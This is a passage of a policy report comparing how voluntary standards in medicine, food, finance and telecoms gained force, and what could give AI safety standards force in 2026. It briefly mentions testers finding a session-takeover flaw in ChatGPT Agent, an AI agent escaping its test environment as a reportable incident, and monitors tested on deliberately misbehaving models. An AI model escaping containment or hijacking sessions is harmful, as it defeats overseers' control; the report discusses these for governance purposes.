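Individual institutes have had more effect through private agreements with developers. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and both did so by giving the American institute access to their models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found a way for an attacker to take over a session of its ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. The fix was a real change in practice,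 but OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to make it. A finding that called for months of delay would be a harder test of these agreements.

A developer could also dispute such a finding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that the British institute itself has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The paper also describes the difficulty of showing that a system is dangerous. A model that cannot answer difficult questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, because a novice might still fail in the laboratory. One proposed solution is a controlled trial of whether novices get further with the model's help, which would be slower and more expensive than a set of questions but much harder to dismiss.

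The institutes also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

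## What separates guidance that changed practice from guidance that did not

AI safety institutes have to ask developers for access to unreleased models, while a drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until the company hands over its data. The table compares the main cases on this and other points. In the last column, "strong" means firms do something they would be unlikely to have done without the guidance or a rule based on it. "Moderate" means the evidence suggests this but has other plausible explanations, and "weak" means there is little evidence or another cause is more likely.

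| Guidance | What it asked of firms | Cost to the firm | What gave it force | Uptake | Evidence of changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH E14 | Test new drugs for effects on heart rhythm | $2–4 million a study | Drug regulators | All three founding ICH regions | Strong |
| ICH Common Technical Document | Use one format for drug applications | Low, and saves repeat work | Drug regulators, compatibility | All ICH regions | Strong, for paperwork |
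| ICH Q12 | Agree in advance which factory changes need approval | Preparation, repaid later | Nothing, for companies | Low among newer ICH members | Weak |
| Codex guideline on GM plants | Compare a new crop with a conventional one | DNA analysis, field trials, allergy tests | Importing countries' regulators | Several national systems | Strong that firms test, weak that Codex is the reason |
| Codex limits for hormones and ractopamine | Keep residues in meat below a limit | Little | Trade law | EU and China kept their bans | Some producers gave up the drugs entirely |
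| WHO formula code | Stop promoting formula | Lost sales | National law, where enforced | Some law in about three-quarters of countries | Moderate in Ecuador, weak elsewhere |
| WHO guidance on embryo editing | Not to create edited babies | Little, as no industry existed | National bans | Many bans came first | Weak |
| ISO 9001 and 14001 | Set goals, keep records, pass audits | $25,000 to over $100,000 a site for ISO 14001 | Buyers and regulators | Over 2 million certificates | Moderate |
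| ISO 20688-2 | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Staff time, delayed orders | Almost nothing | Leading suppliers already screened | Weak |
| ITU H.264 | Use a common video format | Royalties | Compatibility | 84% of firms in one survey | Strong |
| ITU X.509 | Use a common certificate format | Low | Compatibility, browser makers | Nearly all secure websites | Strong, for the format |
| OSI | Replace existing network protocols | New equipment and software | Government purchasing | Abandoned by the mid-1990s | Weak |
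| ISO/IEC 42001 | Manage AI risks, pass audits | Audit fees, staff time | Buyers | Several large AI companies | Weak |
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Small to publish, large if it delays a model | Reputation | Twelve frameworks by the end of 2025 | Moderate for publishing, weak for conduct |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Send regulators a safety framework | Staff time, possible delays | The AI Act | Most leading American developers | Too early to say |

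### Six possible explanations

In several of the clearest changes, the guidance had the backing of a gatekeeper that could refuse products. Drug companies paid for E14's heart-rhythm studies because regulators could refuse to approve their drugs. Such backing was not enough for OSI. The US government required OSI in its purchases, but the rule did not last because agencies needed working networks more than they needed OSI. A gatekeeper can also enforce a different rule from the international standard. Chinese import rules led American meat companies to stop using ractopamine, although Codex had declared small residues safe.

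Gains from compatibility explain why H.264 and the X.509 certificate format spread. OSI counts against this explanation too, since it was a compatibility standard but could not displace a rival that people already used. Compatibility also cannot explain E14, because a drug company's heart-rhythm study does not become more useful to the company when its competitors run theirs.

Guidance that outsiders can easily check does not always change what firms do. E14 has a numerical limit, and an inspector can recalculate the result. The formula code is also precise in many places. Outsiders can check whether a company gave a mother a free sample, and researchers easily found promotions in most of the shops they visited. But the code was not effective without someone to act on the results.

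Companies seem more likely to keep the precise parts of a promise. Most signatories at Seoul kept the promise to publish a safety framework, which anyone can verify, but left the thresholds in it vague. xAI removed specific thresholds that had been in its draft.

Industry's part in the drafting is a weaker explanation. Drug companies helped write E14, and engineers from large firms worked on H.264. But computer makers also worked on OSI for years, and AI companies have weakened frameworks they wrote themselves. Companies can also come to follow guidance they disliked, as drug makers did with Europe's 1997 guidance on heart rhythm. Industry experts are still worth including because they may make a text more workable, but their involvement doesn't guarantee that their employers will follow it.

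E14 changed practice even though the studies it called for were expensive, so it is also the clearest evidence that low cost does not explain which guidance succeeds. Publishing a safety framework costs a large AI company very little, yet six of the Seoul signatories missed the deadline. What a firm stands to lose by complying matters more when nobody can penalise it for refusing. Most of the Seoul signatories were willing to publish a document, but the leading developers have since retreated from promises to pause, a step that could lose them their position in the market.

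A small number of gatekeepers may help guidance change practice more than a small number of firms does. Secure web connections spread across hundreds of millions of sites with different owners, and a handful of browser makers could show a warning to visitors to all those sites. Infant formula has few firms, which should make the industry easier to influence because the firms can watch one another and outsiders can watch them all. Yet even the best company in ATNI's index fell far short of the code.

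None of the six explanations works alone. The best-fitting pattern is that firms take on a real burden for others' benefit when someone checks that specific behaviour and can withhold something the firms need. ISO 14001 is a partial exception, since it appears to have had some effect on American plants despite its weak sanctions, but those plants also faced government inspectors.

### Whether high compliance means much

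A standard that everyone follows may require little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, using a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier music.

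Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect everyone to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They think many treaties are shallow, which is why states largely comply with them despite little enforcement. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They point out that most of the reduction in emissions came before countries ratified it.

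#### Why deeper agreements need stronger penalties

A model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty supports the argument. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other country will then abandon the treaty for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers chosen for the model, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

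The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the same pattern appears in the earlier example of two firms that each saved $2 million by skipping a $6 million safety test. Suppose a more thorough test costs $20 million, and each firm's test is worth $12 million to both itself and the other firm. If both run it, each gains $4 million, compared with $2 million from the simpler test. But a firm that skips the thorough test saves $8 million, so the penalty has to be four times as large to deter it. A regulator that can impose only a small fine could enforce the simple test while many firms ignore the thorough one.

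Downs and colleagues also use the history of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. An inspector can see a tank in port far more easily than a discharge at sea. Ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

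#### The managerial view

This criticism was aimed at the managerial school, whose members, according to Downs in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argue that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states rarely break treaties deliberately. More often the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or expertise to comply, or the changes take longer than expected. A government that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide, for example, has to write regulations and then get power stations and drivers to change their behaviour. Sanctions are expensive and difficult to organise, and they do little for a government that cannot comply.

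On this view, a loose agreement can be worth having when governments will not accept strict rules, because a general commitment may lead to more serious work, while holding out may produce nothing. Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, judged by what it is meant to protect. They say that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so they treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption rather than a proven fact.

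One of their examples supports the other side. Members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

#### Which cases fit which view

The formula code fits the view of Downs and colleagues well. It asked companies to give up profitable sales methods, and they often kept using them where nobody enforced the code. E14 also fits, because it was demanding and strongly enforced. So do the management standards, because firms can fully comply with them while setting their own targets. H.264 does not help settle the dispute, since Downs and colleagues accept that agreements need little enforcement when nobody gains by cheating.

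The managerial view explains other results better. Codex members name a lack of money and local capacity as barriers to using its texts, and Ethiopia's inspectors worked from checklists that did not mention formula marketing. ICH regulators had adopted several recent guidelines before they had enough suitable products to apply them to. In these cases, training, staff or time would probably help more than a penalty. Companies could also plausibly argue that the original formula code did not cover toddler milk, so the Assembly helped by clarifying the code.

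Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment reflects both kinds of problem. The company complained of unclear tests and unworkable security measures, which are the kinds of difficulty that Chayes and Chayes describe. It was also reluctant to stop alone, which is a problem of incentives that better tests would not change.

Both theories were written for treaties between states, not for companies. A government that breaks a treaty usually stays in office, while a company that ignores a standard can lose its licence, its customers or its insurance. Enforcement may therefore be easier against companies, provided that someone with the power to enforce the standard wants to do so.

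### The Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee

Two bodies that set financial standards provide a test of this pattern. Neither can legally compel a government or bank to do anything. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on possible models for governing AI, includes a case study that covers both.

#### Public lists of countries

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 40 recommendations, FATF asks governments to make banks and some other businesses identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Teams of experts assess each country. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" if they have agreed to fix them, and on a "black list" if they are not cooperating.

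Grey-listing may make foreign banks and investors more cautious, though it does not forbid any transaction. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors restrict a listed country's access to capital, which pressures its government to change policy. If this is right, banks help enforce FATF's standards by acting on its list.

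Estimates of the financial damage from grey-listing vary widely. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. They also summarise earlier work on payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but did not consistently send fewer.

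The latest estimate, in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), is a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It may be smaller partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the extra effect of the formal listing, and banks can react earlier, while FATF is still assessing a country. They also found that inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that fixes its laws may therefore still have lower inflows than before it was listed.

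Morse estimated that foreign banks' lending and deposits fell by around 15% after grey-listing, but the sample included only ten listed countries. In a larger sample, with 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. This is not very surprising, because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients. But a government that expects grey-listing to hurt has a reason to change its laws even if it is wrong.

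FATF (2022) reports that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but the practice of banks and other businesses has lagged behind. Of the 120 countries assessed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector. About half had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

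The difference between laws and practice is consistent with the idea that guidance mainly changes the behaviour that a gatekeeper checks. For years, the easiest thing for FATF to check was whether a country had passed the right law. The penalty also falls on the whole economy, including honest exporters, rather than just on the bank that failed to check its customers. In late 2025, FATF began a new round of assessments that puts more weight on results. A faster rise in ratings for private-sector prevention than in earlier rounds would support this explanation. Even then, nobody would know whether less money was being laundered, because criminals hide it.

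#### Bank capital

The Basel Committee is made up of central banks and bank supervisors. In its 1988 accord, the committee asked internationally active banks to hold capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. For example, a bank with $100 million in business loans, which count in full, and $100 million in mortgages, which count at half, has $150 million in weighted assets and needs $12 million of capital.

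The Basel Committee's members wrote its capital accord into their own rules, as drug regulators do with ICH guidelines, and more than a hundred countries eventually followed. Foreign banks had an extra reason to accept the accord because the United States and Britain had agreed on a common approach in 1987, and these banks wanted to keep operating in New York and London.

By the Basel Committee's own figures, the average capital ratio at major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Supervisors could check the ratio and restrict a bank that fell short, so the rise fits the pattern. But investors were also demanding stronger banks in those years, and several countries tightened their own rules, so we cannot attribute the whole increase to the accord.

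A bank could also raise its ratio without adding capital. If the bank in the example replaced $50 million of business loans with government bonds that had a weight of zero, its weighted assets would fall to $100 million and its ratio would rise from 8% to 12%. The swap might make the bank safer, or it might only exploit a weight that understated the bonds' risk. An exact limit is less useful when firms use their own estimates to show that they meet it. Later rules let large banks estimate risk with their own models. When the committee asked banks in 2013 to assess the same hypothetical loans, their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points from a 10% benchmark.

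### What so few cases can establish

This kind of comparison is most useful for ruling out general claims. OSI alone shows that a powerful buyer does not guarantee success, and E14 alone shows that firms will sometimes follow expensive guidance. Neither shows how often the same would happen elsewhere. The six explanations, treated as yes-or-no features, could combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 15 rows. Several of those rows are also related, since the same drug regulators back all three ICH guidelines.

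The cases are not a random sample either, because researchers write about standards that were successful, controversial or spectacular failures, and few people study one that everybody ignored. The table omits texts that a committee could not agree to start, such as the Codex proposals on cell-cultured food. The ratings in the last column involve judgement, and another reader might rate ISO 14001 as weak or the GM plant guideline as moderate.

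A gatekeeper may influence how much a standard asks for, as well as how well firms follow it. Drug regulators could write a demanding test into E14 because they knew they could enforce it. WHO's committee on genome editing knew it had no such power, and its framework consists largely of questions. Making ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory would not necessarily have an effect like E14's, because its drafters left each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

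Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because fewer other things differ. One such comparison is between advertising for toddler milk and for infant formula in Ecuador. Another is between drug companies' use of thorough QT studies before and after regulators accepted a cheaper alternative, when the companies quickly moved away from them. The only randomised evidence comes from the audit experiment in Gujarat, where the law already limited the plants' pollution.

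## What could give voluntary standards force over frontier AI

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so in principle a gatekeeper could supervise all of them. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Developers also sell to governments and large businesses that could set conditions on their purchases, and regulators are emerging in the United States, Europe and China. In these respects frontier AI resembles the drug industry, but several differences make standards harder to write and enforce.

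### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes much faster than medicine. ICH took ten years to accept a cheaper heart-rhythm test, and the human heart did not change in that time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A standard written for five or six developers might then have to cover hundreds.

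Outsiders also see little of what developers do. Companies use new models internally before release, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside these companies. Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose and calculated them itself.

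Measurement is less mature in AI than in medicine. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm.

A company or country that exercises caution alone can fall behind its rivals. E14 applied to every drug company in the main markets, so none lost ground to a competitor by complying. No AI standard applies to all American developers, let alone Chinese ones. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that American restrictions on releasing and exporting models could hand Chinese companies a victory.

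Some of the harm may also be irreversible. A regulator can take a drug off the market, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control. A gatekeeper therefore has to act before release, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### What each gatekeeper could refuse

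| Gatekeeper | What it could refuse a developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Foreign access to a model | Used in June 2026, criteria unpublished |
| Regulator proposed in Congress | Permission to release a model | Three proposals, none of them law |
| European Commission | Access to the EU market | Powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| China's internet regulator | Registration of a public chatbot | In use, largely to control content |
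| Public buyers | Contracts | Used against a developer's safeguards |
| Insurers | Cover | No general duty on developers to insure |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Computing power | Limits on sales to China, no common safety condition |

#### Pre-release access and export controls in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the order created no licensing requirement, and the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing or new law authorized it.

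On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE, OpenAI agreed under pressure and said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

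Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Think tanks on the left and right agree. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as an involuntary preapproval system.

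These episodes show that the American government can stop a release within days, but not that it can enforce a standard, because nobody outside the process knows what a model has to do to pass. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would share the framework only with selected companies. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Conner notes that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, the framework could prevent the British institute from testing an American model before release.

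Secret criteria also make it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and raises the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute. The government may have had a real security reason, since Fable 5 was the public version of a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. If the criteria were published, outsiders could judge whether security justified the decision.

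#### The bills before Congress

Three proposals would put this power on a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

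The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a standard the force that drug law gives E14, because one authority could set the requirement, run the test and refuse release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. The Act has one Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but he has not formally joined the revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

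A new law might not cover models that anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

#### European and Chinese law

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and developers of such models must assess them and report serious incidents. A company could avoid some of these duties by not selling in Europe, but it would give up a large market. The law's weakness is that a company can train a model and use it in its American offices for months before offering it to Europeans.

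China can block a chatbot's release to its public, a power that the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes as a veto. The institute warns that pre-release vetting would give an American administration similar leverage to demand political concessions. This fear is reasonable, because the Chinese tests do include political content. Clear criteria and appeals to a court would reduce the danger, and drug regulators work under both.

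In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covered deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. It also exempted technology that was already public. The controls would give Beijing more say over which technology leaves the country but would do little to make developers test for dangerous capabilities.

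#### Public buyers

Governments could refuse to buy models whose developers ignore a safety standard. So far, the best-known use of government buying power in AI has been against a company's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to loosen limits on military use. The Pentagon also signed agreements with several other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

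A military buyer wants a model that follows its orders, which may conflict with a safety standard. Purchasing rules would therefore need to come from a body with a wider duty to the public, such as a legislature. The failure of OSI suggests the rules would also need to leave agencies with good products to buy.

#### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that skips safety tests, or charge it more. Suppose testing cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 2% to 1%. The expected yearly cost of claims falls by $5 million, so the insurer could discount the premium by up to that amount.

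Insurance works less well for the worst risks. If a company has $100 billion in assets and causes $1 trillion in damage, it goes bankrupt and most victims receive nothing. It has little financial reason to insure against the other $900 billion, and no insurer could pay such a claim. Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would make developers want more cover, but insurers would probably be most useful for moderate harms such as faulty software or fraud.

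#### Chip makers and cloud companies

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can find it, withhold it and count it, which they can't do with an algorithm. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to a developer that ignored a standard, and a cloud company could refuse to rent them.

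Neither has much reason to turn away a large customer for the public's benefit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so a rival that one of them cut off on safety grounds would be suspicious. Governments can require suppliers to refuse, as the American export controls on chips do, but enforcement is difficult. Hashim and colleagues describe congressional hearings in December 2026 about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known about the diversion.

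### Whether WTO rules could help

The WTO's SPS Agreement names Codex as a standards body for food safety, but no WTO agreement names one for AI safety. ISO standards could count as international standards under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, but that agreement covers only goods. It would apply to a robot with AI inside, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. WTO rules on services contain much less about international standards.

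Trade law could also discourage governments from setting rules stricter than an international standard. If ISO published a weak standard on testing AI in industrial machines and the EU demanded stricter tests on imports, an exporting country could cite the ISO standard against the EU, as the United States cited Codex standards in the dispute over beef hormones. Governments could also invoke the WTO's national security exceptions, and many already see AI as a national security issue.

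WTO rules could still protect a small country that copied a strong standard into its law if a larger country filed a complaint against it. But the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, so even a clear violation may go unresolved.

### A standard for testing models and reporting incidents

Suppose the network of AI safety institutes published a standard with three requirements:

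- A developer gives an outside tester 30 days with each new frontier model before releasing it, without the safeguards that customers will face.
- The tester checks for specified abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and records how much time and computing power the tests used.
- The developer tells its national authority within 72 hours about any serious incident, such as the theft of model weights or an AI agent escaping from its test environment.

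The institutes could probably write this faster than ISO, since several have already run tests together. But many developers would hesitate to follow it voluntarily. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion sees a 20% chance that testing will delay a release by a month, at a cost of $300 million. Before the tester's fee, testing then costs it $60 million on average. If a law set the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, skipping the test would cost more on average once the chance of paying that fine exceeded 4%. If the delay would instead lose the developer $3 billion of business to a rival, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

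Under the American framework, government testers could use the standard during their 30 days of early access. But keeping the process secret would limit the standard's force, because a developer could not show customers or foreign regulators that it had passed. Export controls could stop a dangerous model, but they were not designed to require a particular test or an incident report. The MONITOR or SAFE bill could create the missing legal duty if Congress passed it.

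The standard would gain the most force through European law, since the AI Act already requires model evaluations and incident reports. The European Commission could cite the standard in a revised code of practice. To create a presumption of conformity, however, the Commission would have to request a formal European standard, and the first one for high-risk systems took 41 months.

China's regulator could add the tests to its own tests for registering models. American officials would then have to decide whether to trust the results, and neither government is likely to let the other's testers examine its best unreleased models. The institutes could partly avoid this problem by agreeing on test methods without exchanging models.

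Buyers would be unlikely to demand a certificate that a model cannot help terrorists, because they would gain little from it. A bank that buys a chatbot wants it to be accurate and secure. Similarly, a laboratory that buys DNA gains little from its supplier's checks on other customers.

The White House accord creates some demand for auditors without relying on buyers. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of later legislation. The six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to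 finish their work.

So the auditors may start before there are standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. The test standard could fill that gap if the White House or the companies adopted it. But the companies would still choose their auditors, an arrangement that produced widespread false reports in Gujarat.

**Compatibility.** Testers would benefit from using the same software and reporting format, so those parts of the standard could spread without any pressure. Sharing them would make test results easier to compare, but would not give a developer a reason to delay a release after a bad result.

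**Reputation.** Publishing good test results helps a company's image. Reporting incidents may hurt it, because a company that reports five incidents looks worse than one that conceals ten. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law and policy at the legal research institute LawAI, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with power to investigate serious incidents.

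A regulator also has to learn of incidents that companies do not report. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, and that they will report incidents. This could work well if the evaluators can speak freely and Anthropic cannot dismiss them for doing so. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the risk of dismissal by using government staff.

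The example standard still does not specify which result should stop a release. The institutes could agree on a reporting format within months, but they might argue for years about how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Adopting the reporting rules first would make sense because the reports would supply evidence for setting a limit, as early heart-rhythm studies did for the later version of E14.

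### The proposal to limit capability

Some developers now want to agree on limits before such evidence exists. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

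#### What perplexity measures

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity shows how uncertain its predictions are on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

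A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the model improves and that probability rises to 1/3, its perplexity falls to 3. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so either can be calculated from the other. A limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and developers would agree not to train models that fell below it.

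Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it gives one number, which an outsider with access to the model could recalculate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks it is a better basis for pacing AI development than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands.

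#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy for developers to game, and push them towards reinforcement learning.

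Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, such as writing working code. Perplexity is measured before this stage, so two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could carry out a cyberattack. A developer might also leave some material out of pretraining to keep the model's perplexity above the floor, then teach the model that material later.

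Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models were gaining 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. Progress under a cap could well be faster than the estimate, because developers would put more effort into the later stages of training.

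#### Why the safeguards need a measure too

The education technology writer Stephen Downes is more dismissive, calling the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). This is too harsh on the perplexity figure, which an auditor could check, but fair on the other half of the proposal, which lets a company pass a limit once it has "sufficient safeguards". Nobody has proposed a number for those safeguards. If each company judges its own, even a precise limit will hold only until a company decides it is ready to go further.

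E14 avoided this problem because the drug regulator judged the result and each study included a drug with a known effect to prove that the test could detect one. A similar check for AI might measure how reliably a company's monitoring system catches models that testers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the system missed many of them, the company would have to stay below the limit. This check would be imperfect, since a model that misbehaves without being trained to might be harder to catch.

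A limit based on several measures would be harder to game than a limit based on one. Pachocki proposed using loss and other measurements, and Kaplan's objections are a good reason to include tests of the finished model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require developers to set and obey bounds on how fast capabilities grow, so the government could enforce such a limit.

### The antitrust obstacle

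Rivals who agree to limit what they develop may break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements are weak evidence of a secret deal, but a written pact on capability limits would make such a case much stronger.

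The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test method or a warning about a software flaw does not stop anyone from competing. Agreeing not to build a better product before a certain date looks much more like a cartel, even if the motive is safety. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's version, labs could adopt the limits individually, which may carry less risk than a joint promise. But a company acting alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

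Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since the five leading developers could use an exemption to keep out new competitors.

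Australia's competition regulator stopped allowing infant formula makers to jointly limit their advertising, partly because it doubted that the limits worked. AI companies could make a better case for permission if their agreement had a published standard, outside checks and an expiry date. A binding rule would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

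### Proposals for international institutions

#### Existing standards bodies

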